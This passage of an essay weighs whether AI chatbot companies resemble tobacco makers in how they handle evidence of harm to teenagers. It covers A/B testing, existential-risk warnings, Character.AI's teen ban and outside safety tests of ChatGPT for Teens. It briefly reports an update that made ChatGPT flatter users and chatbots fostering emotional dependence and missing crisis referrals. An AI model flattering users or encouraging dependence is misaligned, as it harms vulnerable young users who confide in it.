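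The logs make it much harder for a company to say that it could not have known. Companies already test new versions on some of their users, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update. If OpenAI gave each of two versions to about 1.1 million randomly chosen users, it would probably detect a 10% relative difference in the share who show signs of suicidal planning, which it has estimated at 0.15% a week. The test would involve only about 0.2% of the more than a billion weekly users OpenAI now claims.

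The result would need careful interpretation, because people might stop confiding in a colder version, making it look safer than it was, and because signs of planning are not deaths. A test of that size would also include too few minors to judge the effect on them separately. Even so, no cigarette maker could have compared two products so quickly. If OpenAI has made such a comparison, it has better evidence than any outsider. If it has not, part of its uncertainty is its own choice, as Purdue's was when it did not run a one-year trial of its painkillers.

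### Ordinary benefits

Teenagers use chatbots for homework, practical questions and company. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports "promising gains in student performance" from its own early evaluation of study tools, and cites research that students remember more when they test themselves than when they reread. Because they are useful, chatbots are more like opioids, which relieve severe pain, than like cigarettes. But opioid makers used the drugs' success in hospitals to sell them for chronic back pain, where nobody had shown that they worked. Similarly, evidence that a chatbot is a good tutor is weak evidence that it is a good confidant.

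Haidt, in *Social-Media Companies' Worst Argument*, warns that the tobacco industry also claimed health benefits, such as less anxiety and a slimmer waist. Claims of benefit need the same kind of evidence as claims of harm. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, would ask "Compared to what?" about both. A chatbot that gives mediocre advice could harm a teenager who would otherwise have talked to a parent, but help one who would have talked to nobody.

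Banning chatbots over a false alarm would take away their benefits, so those benefits support a company's argument against a ban. They do not affect how likely the harm is, so a company that lists them when someone asks about suicide has not answered the question.

### Companies that warn about AI

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Cigarette makers never warned the public of a danger on that scale from their own industry.

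Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that warnings of existential risk help AI companies as doubt helped tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril is a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In his account, the tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives move attention to future harm. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new models, but none of the executives who signed paused. Politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of extinction made those problems look minor and made the companies look like the only people who could control the technology. The president of the European Commission repeated the warning that September,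 praised voluntary American rules a few seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in secret and thinks they saw that the story worked.

The main reply is that the warnings are sincere and older than the products. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes the current predictions of doom and traces their reasoning to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Kayser-Bril says that government documents such as those of 2016 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. However, a White House report from October 2016 did discuss the fear of losing control to superintelligent machines, though it concluded that the fear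 should have little influence on current policy.

This history shows that the companies did not invent the idea to escape regulation. They could still have found it useful later, as Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute did with Fisher's sincere hypothesis about genes.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. On this view, such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns companies' public statements towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They reply that ChatGPT better explains the investment, that executives in other industries usually played risks down, and that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,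 which organised the call for a pause, but anyone can check these points. The points are strongest against the claim that politicians have ignored present harms and weaker against the claim that companies benefited.

Public opinion has been easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who read warnings of catastrophe worried more about catastrophe and no less about present harms. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence about individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention, which is what Kayser-Bril was writing about.

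Whatever happened in Brussels, talk of extinction has not kept American states from passing chatbot laws or suing OpenAI.

A company's warnings about extinction are little evidence of its candour about harm to teenagers, since it may be frank about one danger and evasive about another. Its admissions about present harms are more informative. Altman has described emotional overreliance on ChatGPT as a "really common thing" among young people (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI also published an estimate of how many of its users are suicidal and admitted its mistake over the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. The cigarette makers volunteered nothing comparable, so these admissions make OpenAI's remaining doubts somewhat more credible.

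A company can also cite a danger it admits as a reason to keep selling. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* quotes Altman saying that the risks are real and that the only proper way to address them is "to ship product and learn". Learning from release tests the product on the public, as Kehoe's rule did. This approach is easier to defend if the company measures harm and publishes the results.

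### Concession, repair or cigarette filter

Chatbot companies have changed their products for minors much faster than cigarette makers changed theirs, but the changes may not be improvements. The cigarette makers' best-known change was the filter. Filter brands grew from under 1% of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half in 1960, as worried smokers switched instead of quitting. Many then inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and one early filter contained asbestos. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

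Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025). The ban took effect on 25 November, according to the Australian regulator eSafety. The company acted under pressure, and it removed the disputed feature instead of adding a filter. The ban is poor evidence that the company believed its chatbots had caused deaths. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs.

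Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but critics questioned the age checks it depended on. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* also reports a Berkeley bioethicist's warning that children who lost a companion too abruptly might harm themselves. Nobody can tell whether teenagers did better or worse after the ban without knowing who had been using the service, and those records are now involved in the company's bankruptcy.

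ChatGPT for Teens is harder to classify. OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, told the Associated Press that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot. The new version is not supposed to suggest that it has feelings. For the most detailed outside test so far, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts, running the same ones before and after the launch. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

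| What OpenAI announced | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Safety alerts to parents in limited high-risk situations | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts after explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating; alerts only from accounts with weeks of such talk |
| Automatic placement of users who seem to be under 18 or say they are 13 to 17 | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even after the user claimed to be 13 |
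| No romantic language or encouragement of emotional dependence | Refused explicit sexual role-play, but still talked like a friend |
| Stronger protections on subjects such as self-harm | Missed more than one in four crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary |
| Study tools that guide students to an answer | A "Show me the answer" button skips the guidance |

Some protections worked and others got worse after the launch. The comparison is good because the prompts stayed the same, though OpenAI may have altered the underlying model in the same weeks for other reasons. The finding about age is less certain. OpenAI estimates age partly from when and how people use an account, and a professional tester may not behave like a 13-year-old. Still, nothing changed after the chatbot acknowledged the stated age.

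The results resemble those of the SAFE-Teen tests, where telling a chatbot that its user was a minor helped with romantic and sexual limits but not with indirect signs of suicide risk. Protection improved most where a breach is easiest to recognise. ChatGPT for Teens therefore fixes part of the problem. But if parents relied on alerts that did not arrive, it would also give them false confidence, as filters gave smokers, and the institute worries about this. OpenAI can fix the alerts far more easily than anyone could make a safe cigarette, so its response to these results will be better evidence of its intentions than the launch was.

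### The accusers and their interests

Much of the public case against chatbots comes from people who benefit when others believe it. Plaintiffs' lawyers earn fees if they win. State attorneys general, most of whom face elections, can gain popularity for themselves and money for their states. Ingram argues that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion without conclusive proof that its products made teenagers ill or that the company was convinced they did. Newspapers attract more readers by reporting a teenager's death than by reporting a teenager's success at school.

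Campaigners have their own reasons to emphasise children. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public worries more about immediate harms, such as job losses and mental health problems, than about extinction. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction therefore has a reason to talk about teenagers' mental health, though many people sincerely worry about both. The finding also suggests that talking about extinction would be an odd way for a company to distract voters.

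The Youth AI Safety Institute has mixed interests. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, according to Common Sense Media, which says the institute alone is responsible for its evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists earlier Common Sense Media ratings of "moderate risk" for Anthropic's Claude and "high risk" for ChatGPT. Liao and colleagues, who work mostly for a Singaporean regulator, also found fewer harmful behaviours from Claude than from most chatbots, which makes the milder rating of a funder less suspicious. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens harshly nine months after joining OpenAI in backing a ballot measure, so the partnership evidently did not secure a favourable rating.

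Politicians can also want a particular answer. boyd writes that she reviewed research on children's online safety for a group of state attorneys general. Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, told her to find different data, she writes, because he did not like her findings about sexual predators. He is now a US senator and a sponsor of the GUARD Act.

These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims, particularly when a complaint quotes a few lines from months of conversation, but they do not make the companies' doubts correct. Accusers with a financial interest were right about cigarettes. In the chatbot dispute, nobody has reported a hidden payment to a researcher on the accusers' side like the one behind the alarm over the MMR vaccine.

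### Those who defend the comparison

Several scholars think the comparison with tobacco holds despite the differences. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2026) argues that companies have lied to sell products many times, that there is no reason to think AI companies are different, and that much suggests they are "knowingly" misleading people. Guest relies partly on a European Environment Agency report about warnings that governments ignored. One chapter of that report examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four that were clearly false alarms, which supports Guest's case. But many of the others were still unresolved or had never led to regulation, so the chapter does not show that the other 84 warnings were right.

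Guest has sound evidence that technology companies fund academics and that readers often do not learn of it. "Knowingly" is a stronger charge that requires evidence of what people at a particular company knew, and the public has no such evidence about OpenAI or Character.AI.

O'Connor's *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026) bases its comparison on Meta's internal documents. Those documents concern a critic of social media and provide little evidence about OpenAI or whether chatbots are dangerous.

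Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that existing research had not shown social media to cause worse mental health in young people. In Scientific American's *Google, X and Facebook Are Modern-Day Tobacco Companies*, David Robert Grimes likens this to the tobacco industry's claims. The two are similar, but many independent researchers would have accepted Zuckerberg's statement. Grimes responds by pointing to harmful material on the platforms, though its presence doesn't show how it affects the teenagers who may see it.

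Oreskes relies less on similar wording. She and her co-author became suspicious of four physicists, who disputed climate science and the dangers of tobacco, because the physicists raised technical objections in business newspapers instead of scientific journals. The physicists' private papers hardly discussed the evidence and focused on the threat that regulation posed to freedom. People can therefore spread strategic doubt out of conviction as well as for money. Judging people by where they argue would also count against the accusers, since much of the case against chatbots appears in court complaints and the press.

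The Center for Humane Technology, which produces the podcast, also advised the Raines' lawyers. When the podcast's hosts told Oreskes that AI companies had answered safety concerns by calling for a "science-based" approach, she said the phrase made her nervous but that she would want to know who was using it and what they meant. She also thinks scientists are wrong to answer manufactured doubt by claiming certainty.

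She proposes adaptive management, which means starting with the least regulation likely to work and tightening or loosening it as evidence arrives. The treaty that protected the ozone layer worked this way. The approach suits chatbots better than it would have suited cigarettes, because a rule written for one model may be too strict or too weak for the next. It also requires somebody to keep measuring, which the US Public Health Service failed to do for leaded petrol after 1926.
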